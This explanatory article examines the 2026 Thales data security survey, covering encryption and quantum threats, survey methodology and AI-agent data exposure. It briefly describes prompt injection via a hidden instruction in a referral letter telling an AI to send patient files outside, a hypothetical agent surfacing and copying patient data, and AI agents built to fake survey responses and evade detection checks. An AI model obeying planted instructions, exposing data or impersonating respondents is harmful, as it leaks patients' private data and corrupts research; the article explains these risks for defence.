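# The 2026 Thales survey on AI, quantum computing and data security

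## What Thales published, and the terms needed to read it

The *Thales Data Threat Report* is a yearly survey of how large organisations protect their data. Thales, a French defence, aerospace and digital security company, commissions it, and 451 Research, a technology research group within S&P Global Market Intelligence, conducts it. On 9 October 2026 the journalist David Ramel covered one edition, "Quantum & AI Trends", in THE Journal's *Convergence of AI, Quantum Risks Is Impacting Cybersecurity* (2026) and, in nearly the same words, Campus Technology's *Convergence of AI, Quantum Risks Impacting Cybersecurity* (2026). Both are American trade publications for people who run technology in schools and universities. In both articles, Ramel claims that the adoption of AI and the prospect of quantum computers are putting pressure on organisations' existing security measures. He led with the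 finding that 98% of 3,120 security and IT professionals in 20 countries said they were considering how the two technologies affect each other.

A quantum computer calculates using quantum states and can solve a few kinds of mathematical problem far faster than an ordinary computer. Modern encryption relies on some of those problems being hard to solve. On its web page for the edition, Thales (2026) says the risks from AI are already present and those from quantum computers are further off, but warns that the quantum risks could be greater and advance faster.

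### One survey in several editions

Most of the research that Campus Technology called new was more than seven months old. Thales published its main report for the year on 25 February 2026, subtitled "Data security in the agentic age: AI is the new insider threat". Lichtenberg (2026) covered it in Fortune the same morning. By 2 March, Help Net Security's *AI risk moves into the security budget spotlight* (2026) had reported the same ranking of cloud targets, and the same fall in the share of cloud data that was encrypted, that THE Journal printed in October.

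The "Quantum & AI Trends" edition came out in July. Its web page has no date, but Steele (2026), a Thales public relations manager, presented the edition's "fresh findings" on the company's blog on 28 July, in *Two Threats, One Data Problem*. Thales (2025) had already paired the two subjects in the title of the previous year's report, "AI, Quantum and the Evolving Data Threatscape".

Thales almost certainly did not run a second survey between February and July, although the company does not state this outright on its page for the July edition. Both editions report exactly 3,120 respondents and describe the method in the same words. The February report (Thales, 2026) already contained at least ten of the percentages that Thales published in July, on quantum computing, cloud targets and deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people). Even if views had not changed, two separate random samples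 of this size would produce the same rounded percentage for any one answer only about a third of the time. If the answers were independent of one another, the chance of ten matches would be well under one in ten thousand.

Thales has also reissued this survey in other forms. Its *Defense Industry Data Sheet* (2026), dated July 2026, has the same table of respondents as the February report, including the 51 people in Saudi Arabia. The company describes its *2026 Healthcare Data Threat Report* (2026) as an extract from the main report.

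The answers therefore predate 25 February 2026, though the February report does not say when the fieldwork took place. The exception is a few figures on the July page about the business value of quantum computing, which come from a separate 451 Research study of April 2026. Eurasia Review's *The Next Surprise Attack May Arrive With A Valid Signature* describes one later development that respondents could not have known about. On 16 October, the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude model had designed more efficient circuits for quantum computers, including one for a core step in attacks on a common form of encryption.

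Thales also sells products that protect against the risks in the survey. A week after Steele's post, it launched one for quantum threats, according to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Thales debuts Luna 8 to help organizations mitigate emerging quantum security threats* (2026).

### Keys and the two kinds of encryption

A hospital might store its patient records with a cloud service, a company that rents out storage and software over the internet. Encryption scrambles those records using a mathematical procedure and a long number called a key. Without the right key, the scrambled records look like random data.

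In symmetric encryption, the same secret key encrypts and decrypts the data. The usual method is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. If the hospital uses 256-bit keys, a thief who copies its files would have to search among 2^256 possible keys, or about 10^77. AES is also fast enough for X-ray images and whole databases, so it encrypts most of the data. But the hospital and the cloud service both need the secret key, and they have to agree on it over a network where other people may be listening.

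Public-key encryption solves this problem with a pair of keys. The owner gives the public key to anyone who asks and keeps the private key. The keys are linked by a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, the oldest widely used scheme, the private key depends on two large prime numbers, p and q, and the public key contains their product, N = pq. Any computer can multiply p by q, but today's computers cannot recover them from a 2,048-bit N. Elliptic-curve schemes work with points on a curve. The private key is a number k, and the public key is the point kG, the sum of k copies of a fixed point G. Computing kG from k is easy, but recovering k from kG is very hard.

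When a doctor opens a record, the two kinds of encryption work in turn:

1. The cloud service sends its public key, together with a certificate in which an outside authority vouches that the key belongs to the service.
2. The hospital's computer checks the authority's digital signature on that certificate. Only the holder of a private key can make such a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.
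3. The two machines use public-key arithmetic to agree on a fresh secret key.
4. They encrypt the record itself with AES under that secret key.

Key management is the work of creating all these keys, storing them, replacing them and deciding who may use them. The hospital can leave this to the cloud service, bring its own keys, or hold them itself in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device built for the purpose. The choice determines who can read the records. If the cloud service holds the keys, an intruder with enough control over its systems may be able to unlock the files. No matter who holds the keys, a thief who logs in with a doctor's password doesn't need to break the encryption, because the system decrypts records for any account with permission to see them.

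### What a quantum computer would change

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a large quantum computer to carry out the hard direction of public-key arithmetic. Against RSA, the method takes successive powers of a chosen number a and keeps the remainder of each after division by N. The remainders eventually repeat with some period r. If r is even, a^(r/2) − 1 and a^(r/2) + 1 will usually each share a factor with N. For N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so r is 4 and a^(r/2) is 49. The neighbouring numbers 48 and 50 share the factors 3 and 5 with 15, respectively, and those are its two primes.

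For a 2,048-bit N, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can process a great many exponents in superposition and use interference to reveal the period. A variant of the method recovers k from kG, so it breaks elliptic-curve schemes too. Longer keys would help little, because the attacker's work grows only with roughly the cube of the key's length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by about eight.

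AES has no known pattern of this sort to exploit. The best general quantum attack on it is a search method that Lov Grover published in 1996, which cuts the number of steps from 2^n to about 2^(n/2) for a key of n bits. A 256-bit key would still take about 2^128 steps, which is far too many to carry out. A hospital that uses shorter keys can move to longer ones.

Some of Thales's wording blurs the difference. Steele defines Q-Day as the point when a quantum computer can break "today's encryption". Another Thales page correctly limits the definition to public-key cryptography. Steele also writes that public-key encryption protects most data "in transit and at rest". But AES usually encrypts data at rest, such as the hospital's files on the cloud service's disks, and public-key methods matter there only when they protect the AES key.

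That detail determines what an attacker gains from "harvest now, decrypt later" (HNDL), the practice of copying encrypted data today to read it once its encryption can be broken. An attacker who records the whole exchange between the hospital and the cloud service has both the public-key messages from step 3 and the AES-encrypted record from step 4. After Q-Day, the attacker can break the public-key part, obtain the AES key and decrypt the record without attacking AES itself. A thief who took only the encrypted file from a disk would gain nothing from a quantum computer, unless a copy of the file's key was also available, protected by RSA or an elliptic-curve scheme.

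How long the data must stay secret therefore matters as much as the date of Q-Day. If patient records must stay private for thirty years and the hospital takes five years to replace its encryption, the last record it sends under the old system will still be sensitive thirty-five years from now. A quantum computer that arrives before then could expose it. Gulf News' *AI puts encryption to the test as the quantum clock ticks faster* lists healthcare organisations, banks, governments and telecoms companies among those that should weigh this risk. Patrice Caine, the head of Thales, has said that state actors are already collecting encrypted data, according to Rediff's *Thales CEO Warns Of AI-Powered Cyberattacks And Quantum Threats* (2026). Such claims are hard to check from outside because a hospital would not notice someone copying its traffic from a cable.

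Signatures are a separate worry because an attacker who could derive a software supplier's private key could sign a malicious update, and the hospital's computers would accept it as genuine. In the February report, Thales calls this "harvest now, forge later". The attack cannot begin until a quantum computer capable of deriving the key exists, so a hospital that replaces its signature methods before Q-Day avoids most of the harm. With HNDL, traffic that attackers have already copied stays exposed whatever the hospital does.

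### Replacing the encryption

Post-quantum cryptography (PQC), the intended replacement, consists of public-key methods that run on ordinary computers, so the hospital needs no quantum hardware to use them. They rely on problems that Shor's method does not help solve. The US standards agency NIST published the main ones in August 2024. IEEE Computer Society (2026) lists them as ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, for signatures.

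ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on the mathematics of lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly, an attacker sees a large set of linear equations, b = As + e, and has to recover the secret s, where e is a small random error added to each equation. Ordinary algebra would recover s if there were no errors, but no one has published a practical method for doing so with the errors at the sizes in use, on either a classical or a quantum computer.

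ML-KEM and ML-DSA are designed to resist quantum attacks, but no one can guarantee that they will. Elektroniktidningen's *AI kan påskynda kvanthotet*, a Swedish trade press article, reports that Anthropic's models found a new theoretical quantum attack on the mathematical problems the two standards rely on. The attack needs quantum computers far more powerful than anyone can foresee. Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point told the magazine that the standards do not need replacing but that their safety margins have shrunk.

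This is also the argument for crypto-agility, the ability to replace one encryption method with another without rebuilding the system. A hospital may have encryption in its imaging software, its backups, its connection to the cloud service and the devices on its wards. If each supplier has hard-coded a particular method, every change becomes a separate project, whereas if the programs all use a shared component, the hospital can update that component. Tal expects prepared organisations to change algorithms in a routine update and unprepared ones to face a crisis. A hospital that moves to PQC without crypto-agility would have to repeat the whole migration if one of the new methods failed.

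### Three meanings of "AI risk"

Encryption at least has fixed terms. "AI risk" covers several different things in the Thales material, and the hospital can help to separate them.

Suppose the hospital installs an AI agent to draft discharge letters. An agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools, accounts and data. This one needs to read patient records, and if the IT department gives it an account that opens every file, a request about one patient may pull in another patient's psychiatric notes without any attack taking place. The February subtitle refers to this danger, and in the press release of the same day, Thales' *AI* (2026), the company describes AI as shifting "from a tool to a trusted insider". In the main report, Thales concludes that encryption is mandatory because AI uses so much data. But encryption restrains an agent only where the hospital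 withholds the key, and the system will decrypt any record the agent has permission to read.

Attackers can also target the agent as a way into an organization's systems. An outsider might hide an instruction in a referral letter, telling any AI system that reads it to send patient files to an outside address. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Other attackers may tamper with a model's training data or break into the servers that run it.

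Attackers can also use AI themselves. For example, a caller with a cloned voice might pose as a senior doctor and persuade a hospital's help desk to reset a password, even if the hospital doesn't use AI. The same heading covers AI that writes convincing fraudulent emails or looks for flaws in software. According to Rediff, Caine said that attacks that once needed teams of experts can now potentially be carried out with AI-enabled tools.

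Thales does not separate these meanings in the February report. Its list of growing AI attacks puts attempts to expose sensitive data first and AI-generated misinformation, including deepfakes, second, although a deepfake deceives people and need not touch the victim's AI systems. The remedies have little in common. Narrower permissions would limit what the over-privileged agent could do, a ban on sending files outside the hospital would reduce the harm from the hidden instruction, and a rule that the help desk must call doctors back on a known number would stop the caller with the cloned voice.

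Steele argues that AI and quantum computers are "converging on one target: enterprise data". The hospital's patient records are such a target, since all these routes can end with their exposure, but the defences overlap much less. PQC would not stop an agent or an impostor who comes in through a valid account, and tighter permissions would not protect traffic that someone has already recorded. For both problems, the hospital first has to know which records it holds, where they are and who has the keys.

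## How the survey was carried out and what it can show

Respondents to the Thales survey filled in a web questionnaire about their own organisations. Thales' *Data Threat Report* (2026), the main report from February, describes the method in three sentences at the end, next to tables of countries, industries and revenues. Outsiders have to rely mostly on those sentences and the counts beside the charts to work out how the survey was done.

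### Who answered

451 Research appears to have aimed for a set number of people in each country, because the totals are at or just above round numbers. There are 502 respondents in the United States, about 250 each in the UK, France and Germany, about 200 each in India, Japan and Brazil, and 152 in Australia. Ten other places have about 100 each, New Zealand has 52 and Saudi Arabia has 51. Thales mentions no weighting for the size of each country, and its percentages match the raw counts, so a country's effect on the worldwide percentages depends on how many respondents it has. Denmark counts about half as much as India, and mainland China isn't included.

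Healthcare had the most respondents (263), followed by retail, manufacturing and financial services. Education had 141. About 80% of respondents (2,487) work for organisations with annual revenue below $1 billion, and only 231 work for organisations with revenue of $2 billion or more.

451 Research screened out people who knew too little about the subject or who said their organisation's revenue was below $100 million. The minimum was $250 million in some countries, which Thales does not name. The survey therefore excludes small firms and clinics, and many schools, although two of the magazines that covered it in October are for people who work in education.

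Thales' *Country Data Sheet United Kingdom* (2026) describes the survey method in the same words as the February report, and neither gives the fieldwork dates. Readers can't tell whether the answers were weeks or many months old when Thales first published them, which matters for questions about AI attacks.

Thales also states that the research "makes no causal claims", which is appropriate because the survey only records which answers occur together. However, the company does not always keep to this. Among organisations that had failed a compliance audit in the previous year, 6% reported no past breach, compared with 30% of those that had passed. Thales lists this as a key finding and says audit failures are "linked to higher breach risk". Weak security could cause both the failed audit and the breach, or auditors could look harder at an organisation after a breach and fail it. Thales also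 suggests that complex security operations "may be a major causal factor" in breaches, because respondents most often blamed human error, but the survey has no comparison that would test this.

### Sampling error and the error it leaves out

Suppose 451 Research had drawn its 3,120 respondents at random from a complete list of security and IT managers at eligible organisations. The luck of the draw would still push each percentage a little off the true value. If n people answer and a share p of them choose some option, the usual 95% margin of error is

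1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin of error is widest when half the respondents give a particular answer. It is then about ±1.8 percentage points for 3,120 people, ±6 for the 252 in the UK and ±14 for the 51 in Saudi Arabia. So if half of the Saudi respondents gave a particular answer, the true share among Saudi managers could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%.

No such list exists for 20 countries, and Thales does not say where 451 Research found its respondents. Web surveys of professionals usually recruit from commercial panels, whose members have signed up to answer questionnaires for a reward. People who join a panel and accept an invitation to a survey on data threats may differ from colleagues who don't.

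A made-up example shows why a bigger sample does not correct for uneven participation. Suppose 40% of all security managers have dealt with a breach, and those who have are twice as likely to take part. The survey would then get 80 responses from managers who had dealt with a breach for every 60 from those who had not, so it would report 80 out of 140, or about 57%. With 300,000 respondents instead of 300, the margin of error would be smaller, but the result would still be about 57% rather than 40%.

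By 2010, according to the *AAPOR Report on Online Panels* from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, researchers who worked with volunteer panels generally agreed that the panels had significant biases. In his talk *Opt-in Online Research* at AAPOR's conference in May 2026, the pollster Gary Langer reminded members that the association considers it misleading to report a margin of sampling error for samples of volunteers. Thales avoids this mistake, as its methodology page gives no margin.

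The size of the extra error in this survey is uncertain, but tests on the general public give a rough guide. Pew Research Center (2023) checked online samples of Americans against 28 benchmarks. Volunteer samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average, and panels recruited at random were off by 2.6. Chance alone would put a random sample of 3,120 people off by only about 0.7 points on average. IT managers might be easier or harder to sample than the ordinary adults Pew tested.

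Estimates for smaller groups are likely to be less accurate. David Dutwin, who runs a competing random-sample panel at the research organisation NORC, accepts that volunteer samples often come close to national benchmarks but warns that they become less stable for particular demographic groups (Dutwin, 2025). That is a reason to treat Thales's figures for single countries and industries with more caution than the worldwide ones. Comparisons between years may be more reliable than single figures, since a constant bias would largely cancel out, but only if 451 Research recruits people the same way every year.

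### Ranking questions and shrinking bases

Even with a perfect sample, readers can misunderstand a percentage if they mistake which group it describes or which question was asked. Two of Thales's figures are easy to misread in this way.

451 Research gave respondents a list of security technologies and asked for their first, second and third spending priorities. Security for AI was the first choice of 227 people, the second choice of 257 and the third choice of 306. In total, 790 people, or 25.3% of the sample, put it in their top three. It ranked second overall, behind cloud security, which 1,026 people put in their top three.

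Thales' *Quantum & AI Trends* (2026), the web page for the July edition, merges those two facts. It states that 25% ranked AI security spending as the second-highest category, but 8.2% ranked it second. The order of the list is also less certain than it looks. Identity and access management, the controls on who may log in to what, had 763 mentions, 27 fewer than AI security. That gap is under one percentage point, too small to establish an order reliably even with a random sample. More people chose identity management first (300) than AI security (227).

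The other figure is about stolen passwords and other credentials. Thales reports in its key findings that 67% "are seeing credential theft and misappropriated secrets increasing". According to a note under the chart, this percentage covers only 988 respondents who had reported more attacks on cloud management infrastructure, the consoles and accounts from which an organisation controls its cloud services. About 662 people, or 21% of the full sample, gave this answer. Exactly 988 people also ranked that infrastructure among the top three targets of attack, so both descriptions probably refer to the same people.

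The 67% describes only people who already regarded cloud management infrastructure as a leading target. The 21% is not a better estimate of how many organisations face more credential theft, because the other 2,132 respondents apparently were not asked the question, and some of them may have seen more of it too. The UK data sheet gives a figure of 69% for credential theft. Only 24% of the 252 British respondents named cloud management infrastructure as a top target, so if 451 Research applied the same filter, the British figure is based on about 60 people.

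Other charts in the February report have reduced bases as well:

| Published figure | Share of whom | Approximate number of people | Share of all 3,120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% see more credential theft | 988 who reported more attacks on cloud management infrastructure | 662 | 21% |
| 28% name human error as the cause of a breach | 1,998 whose organisation had a breach | 559 | 18% |
| 53% are on track or ahead with post-quantum changes to certificate management | 2,140 at organisations exploring quantum computing | 1,134 | 36% |

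Thales counted respondents but often reports its results as percentages "of organizations". It does not say whether several people from one company could take part.

The survey's averages can be well above what most respondents reported. Thales reports an average of 89 online software applications per organisation, but only 36% of respondents said they had 50 or more. A minority with hundreds of applications raises the average.

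### What respondents can know

Respondents can only report what they know, and the survey results suggest that this depends on their job. Among chief executives, presidents and managing directors, 78% said their organisation had never had an on-premises breach (one in its own systems rather than in the cloud), compared with 58% of all respondents. The gap was smaller for cloud breaches, at 62% against 54%.

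Thales suggests that the gap may reflect a lack of awareness at the top. This is plausible, since executives may hear only about serious incidents while technical staff may also count minor ones. But the executives could also work for companies that had fewer breaches. Thales doesn't say how many executives took part or what sort of organisations they run. Its key findings compare 78% of "the C-suite" with 57% of "their IT and security teams", which implies that it surveyed executives and staff at the same companies. Nothing in the published method suggests that it did, and the lower figure (given as both 57% and 58% in the report) covers everyone in the survey, including executives.

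Whatever the reason, a 20-point gap is far larger than the sampling error on the full sample. If every respondent had been a chief executive, Thales would have reported on-premises breaches at no more than 22% of organisations, instead of up to 42%. The mix of jobs in the sample therefore affects the total, but the February report has no table of job titles.

The breach figures are also hard to reconcile. The base of 1,998 implies that 64% of respondents knew of a breach and 36% did not. Yet only 30% of those who passed their audits and 6% of those who failed reported no breach, so the share across both groups cannot exceed 30%. Some respondents may have been unsure whether they had had a breach, or may have belonged to neither audit group.

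Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley made a harsher case against security surveys in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). They examined estimates of the money that people and companies lose to cybercrime, and concluded of the surveys that "no faith whatever can be placed in their findings" (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys*, 2011).

In slides on the paper, Florêncio and Herley write an estimate of total losses as the sum of the reported losses, multiplied by the size of the population and divided by the size of the sample. If 1,000 companies answer on behalf of 100,000, each answer counts a hundred times. A respondent who types $500 million instead of $500,000 then adds almost $50 billion to the national total. Losses are also concentrated in a few victims, so honest answers can have the same effect. The researchers found evidence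 that in most of these surveys, most of the total came from a handful of responses, sometimes only one or two.

That part of their criticism mostly doesn't apply to the Thales survey, because respondents tick boxes and one person can move a percentage of 3,120 by only 0.03 points. Their other criticism, that nobody verifies the answers, fully applies. Judging by Thales's description of the method, 451 Research did not inspect anyone's encryption or incident logs. The figures for breaches and encrypted data therefore reflect what respondents believed or were willing to say about their organisations.

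### Invented and automated answers

Some answers to online surveys come from people outside the group being surveyed, and some come from software. Fraud by human respondents is well documented. Op4G and Slice, two American market research companies, sold fabricated survey data for about a decade, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire's *Third Man Pleads Guilty* (March 2026). The companies paid recruits, whom they called "ants", to pose as genuine respondents, and told them how to answer screening questions, how long to spend on a survey and how to hide their location. In the later years, false data accounted for about 90% of the companies' revenue.

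There is no sign that the Thales survey used either company. But 451 Research's published screening also relied on self-reported information, in the form of respondents' answers about their knowledge and their employer's revenue, so someone who knows which answers qualify can pass.

Survey fraud does not always change a study's results. In Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026), the psychologist David Victorson describes discarding data he had bought from Op4G and collecting everything again. His main findings held, with slightly different numbers. But another team, which had studied social media and young adults with cancer, lost confidence in its conclusions and asked the journal to retract the paper.

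AI could make it cheaper to fake survey responses. The political scientist Sean Westwood, in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), built a program that gives a language model an invented age, income, education and home state. The program stores its earlier answers, moves the mouse and makes plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood showed what such a program can do once it has the link to a questionnaire, but did not measure how many such programs were already on survey panels.

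In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood mixes up different problems. A person may ask a chatbot for help with one answer, or hand a whole questionnaire to an AI agent. They argue that it is much harder for an agent to join a panel on its own, build up a credible history and avoid detection over many surveys. One of the five works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

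Two later studies estimated how many survey respondents are AI agents, and their estimates differ. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on commercial AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that separated the two groups well. Every agent with simple instructions failed at least one of the five, as did 2.4% of the people. Across seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% in a sample from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with the other five between 8.6% and 19.6%.

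The second study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), is a preprint led by Prolific's Andrew Gordon. It covers 5,200 respondents on 10 platforms and estimates that AI agents made up 1% or less of respondents on every platform except Mechanical Turk, where the rate was 11–16%. Westwood told the news site Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026) that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't check its detection tool.

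The definitions explain at least part of the difference. A person who pastes in text from a chatbot can fail the tests that Zhang and colleagues used, so their figures may include people as well as agents. Gordon's team found that differences in quality among human respondents mattered several times more than agents did. Panels that recruit their own members did best, and marketplaces that combine many suppliers did worst. The type of panel is therefore one of the more useful things to know about a web survey, but Thales does not disclose it.

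Neither study sampled IT managers at large companies, where the incentives may differ. In a challenge set by Zhang and colleagues, an independent expert who knew the tests and could practise on the survey built an agent that evaded every test it attempted. The agent cost $6.23 per questionnaire, while respondents earned $1. Such an agent would be profitable in a survey that paid managers $20 or more.

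The closest evidence on technical subjects comes from de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), who re-examined four of their own surveys of students and software developers in *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys*. Although they had screened people for programming knowledge, some answers looked AI-written. When they removed those respondents, the results of multiple-choice questions stayed mostly stable, while their reading of the written answers changed more. This is mildly reassuring, because the Thales figures all appear to come from questions with fixed options. However, the researchers had to judge by eye which answers were suspect, so some fakes may have stayed in.

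If a tenth of the respondents were fake, a published percentage could be off by at most ten points, and only if all the fakes gave one answer and all the real respondents gave the other. They could not turn a minority view into a near-unanimous one, but they could badly distort a rare answer, such as the 6% with a failed audit and no breach.

### What Thales sells, and what 451 Research can correct

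Thales sells products for many of the problems in the survey, including its Luna hardware security modules and a CipherTrust tool that finds sensitive data across an organisation's systems. The company reports that at 53% of organisations, cloud providers control the encryption keys for more than half of applications, and it calls this "a missed opportunity". It also reports that organisations use seven data protection tools on average, and recommends consolidation.

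Thales then used the survey's figures in its marketing. On 4 August 2026 Thales (2026) opened its announcement of Luna 8, a module designed for the move to post-quantum encryption, with the survey's results on quantum risk. The Quantum Insider's *Thales Launches Luna 8 Hardware Security Module for Post-Quantum Cryptography Readiness* (2026) carries a fuller text, in which the next sentence offers the product as a way to "turn this readiness into deployment". Thales showed Luna 8 again at its Cyber Summit on 1 October, along with the CipherTrust data-discovery tool and Sentinel Envelope+, which protects software against AI-powered attacks. Rediff described all three as launches at the event, although Thales had announced Luna 8 two months earlier. When Patrice Caine warned in a speech about state actors collecting encrypted data, he also cited the figure of seven tools and argued for integrated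 security platforms.

Thales's commercial interest gives it a reason to ask about problems it can solve and to present high numbers as urgent, but that interest does not make the respondents' answers false.

Hiring 451 Research corrects for some of this, because a sponsor has less opportunity to invent responses or drop inconvenient ones when an outside firm collects them. The February report also includes the counts behind its ranking charts and notes on several figures based on fewer respondents. Outsiders could not have checked the figures for AI spending and credential theft without these details.

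451 Research worked on a survey that Thales commissioned, and the February report does not include the questionnaire or identify who wrote it. 451 Research also took part in the publicity. Thales used its February press release, *AI The New Insider Threat Facing Organizations* (2026), to invite readers to a webinar with 451 Research's chief analyst.

An established fieldwork firm can also make mistakes that its client cannot see. Langer told the AAPOR conference about a 2024 survey, run by the polling company YouGov for the Bible Society, that appeared to show more young British adults going to church. YouGov later admitted that it had not applied some of its anti-fraud checks properly and that fraudulent respondents had shifted the key result by a few points. The Bible Society said it had no access to those checks and had relied on YouGov's assurances.

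Outside fieldwork also does not control what a sponsor writes afterwards. The February report correctly states that one in four respondents ranked AI spending among their top three categories. The mistaken version appeared five months later, on the web page Thales used to promote the July edition.

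## What respondents said about AI and the security of their data

An AI system is most useful to a company when it can read the company's own documents and databases. Thales's February report, *Data security in the agentic age* (2026), argues that most organisations have too little control over their data to allow this safely. Respondents seem to recognise the difficulty. According to Steele, the main obstacles to adopting AI were the quality and governance of data (65%) and the exposure of data (61%). But only 35% counted security among the criteria for a successful AI project, making it second from last on the list.

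### Data that organisations cannot find, label or encrypt

In the survey, 34% of respondents said they had complete knowledge of where their organisation's data was, and 39% said they could classify all of it. Classifying data means labelling it by type or sensitivity, so that a hospital's software, for example, can treat a patient record differently from a leaflet for visitors. Meeting either standard is hard, because a manager who has lost track of even one old server should answer no to both questions. The previous year's edition, Thales' *AI, Quantum and the Evolving Data Threatscape* (2025), also reported that 87% could classify at least half of their data.

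The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Rise in Unstructured Data and AI Security Risks* (2026), another survey that Thales commissioned, points to a similar weakness with files, messages and logs. Respondents were confident in their security but had poor visibility into where this data was.

On average, organisations encrypted 47% of their sensitive cloud data, down from 51% in 2025. THE Journal, citing the July edition, reports that 29% of organisations encrypted more than 60% of this data and 7% encrypted more than 80%.

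The 47% is an average across organisations, so the share of all their data that is encrypted could be very different. If one company encrypts 90% of its 1 terabyte and another encrypts 10% of its 99 terabytes, the average is 50%, but together they encrypt only about 11% of their data. Thales's chart groups the answers into five wide bands, such as 41–60%, so the average is probably an estimate based on the middle of each band.

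Since 2021 the yearly averages for encryption have been 42%, 44%, 45%, 43%, 51% and 47%. If nothing had changed, there would be less than a one in twenty chance of two random samples of about 3,100 people differing by more than 2.5 percentage points. The latest fall was four points, but it followed a rise of eight, and 47% is still higher than in any year from 2021 to 2024. Organisations may really have encrypted more in 2025 and then less in 2026, or the 2025 survey may have reached an unusual group of people. In the report, Thales says only that the figure "has dipped slightly".

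Other answers allow the same comparison:

| Answer | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can classify all their data | 34% | 39% | +5 |
| Average share of sensitive cloud data encrypted | 51% | 47% | −4 |
| New or dedicated budget for AI security | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| Five or more key management systems | 57% | 46% | −11 |
| Rapid change in AI products and suppliers is a leading AI risk | 69% | 70% | +1 |
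| Breach caused by privileged accounts without a second login check (share of those with a breach) | 13% | 12% | −1 |

The one-point changes are too small to mean anything. The other changes are larger than chance would usually produce in random samples. But the survey used volunteers, so even a change of four or five points could come from a different mix of respondents.

In its press release, Thales put the findings on location and classification under the heading "Visibility Gaps Are Widening", but the classification figure improved. The location figures don't show a trend because they measure different things. In 2025, Thales reported the share of respondents with little or no confidence about where their data was (24%), and in 2026 it reported the share with complete knowledge.

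### How an agent turns the gaps into exposure

In a separate 451 Research study that Thales cites, 34% of enterprises already used AI agents embedded in their software, and 73% expected to use them within a year. Most organisations had yet to face the danger from agents when Thales published its report.

The hospital from earlier can show how the danger arises. This time it installs an agent to answer staff questions about hospital policies.

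1. The IT department wants the agent to search the shared drive. Nobody knows which folders contain patient data, so nobody can exclude them, and the agent's account gets access to the whole drive.
2. The hospital forbids AI systems to open files labelled "confidential". Years ago, someone exported a spreadsheet of patients for a billing project and never labelled it, so the rule doesn't cover it.
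3. A nurse asks about billing rules. The agent searches every file it can open and finds the spreadsheet, which no employee had looked at for years.
4. The agent can read the file even if it is encrypted, because its account has permission.
5. The agent puts some names and diagnoses in its answer, and the chat software saves the conversation. The hospital now has patient data in another place that it doesn't know about.
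6. An attacker who steals the agent's password or access token can run the same searches.

An employee with the same account could do all of this, but few people would read a whole drive to answer one question. Poor filing used to give the spreadsheet some accidental protection, which a fast search removes. The usual remedy is least-privilege access, which here would mean letting the agent open only the folder of policies. That is easy if the hospital knows what is in the folder, which is why Thales emphasizes the 34% and 39% figures so heavily.

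The problem grows when one agent connects to many systems. Thales gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which may be able to reach a company's code, cloud resources and the files on its own computers. Each connection also needs a secret, meaning a password, key or token that one program uses to log in to another. Half of respondents ranked managing secrets among their biggest security challenges in software development. Yet tools for managing secrets came last among the spending priorities, and only 348 people (11%) put them in their top three.

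### What Thales means by an insider threat

An insider threat is usually an employee or contractor who abuses legitimate access or uses it carelessly. In Thales's February announcement, Sébastien Cano, who runs the company's cybersecurity products, extends the term to "automated systems that have been trusted too quickly". An AI system can be an insider threat without bad intentions. The hospital's agent did what the nurse asked, using an account the hospital had given it.

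Thales varies in how strongly it claims that AI is an insider threat. The report's subtitle presents AI as already the new insider threat. In the introduction, Thales writes that organisations need better data security so that AI "does not become" one. In the conclusion, it writes that AI still largely serves its users but that loose controls "could allow" agents to become one. The cautious version fits the evidence better, because the report has no figure for how many organisations have had an agent expose data.

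451 Research asked respondents to rank the threat actors that worried them most. The options were three kinds of outside attacker, two kinds of malicious insider, and human error. Because AI systems were not an option, the ranking cannot show how much they worried respondents. Thales claims in its press release that AI systems often work under fewer controls than human users, but gives no survey result to support this.

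When 451 Research asked about AI risks specifically, 70% of respondents chose rapid change in the "AI ecosystem", which the 2025 report defines as the full set of suppliers and technologies in generative AI. No other option got more than 58%. "Agency", the option closest to the insider argument, was new in the 2026 chart.

The 70% figure for ecosystem change is also less striking than Thales suggests. Thales says these respondents ranked it among their top three risks, but three choices per person could add up to at most 300%, and the chart's eight percentages add up to 354%, an average of 44% per risk. Respondents must have been able to choose more than three risks, unless the chart measures something else.

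### Attacks on the cloud and on AI applications

Respondents ranked three kinds of cloud system as the top targets of attack. Cloud storage was in the top three for 35% of respondents, cloud applications for 34% and cloud management infrastructure for 32%. According to THE Journal, the July report links this exposure to the large datasets needed for AI training and to the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure.

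AI may well add to the danger, but these results cannot show that it does. Cloud systems have been the top three targets for three years in a row. The company's announcement of the 2024 edition, *2024 Thales Data Threat Report Reveals Rise in Ransomware Attacks* (ANSA, 2024), already described them as the primary targets. Organisations keep a lot of valuable data in the cloud, which would attract attackers with or without AI.

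Two of the survey's results on attacks against AI applications seem hard to reconcile. Thales (2026) states on the web page for the February report that 61% of respondents said attackers were targeting their AI applications, most often to get at sensitive data. But when respondents ranked targets, only 591 (19%) put AI or agent-based applications in their top three, which placed these applications seventh.

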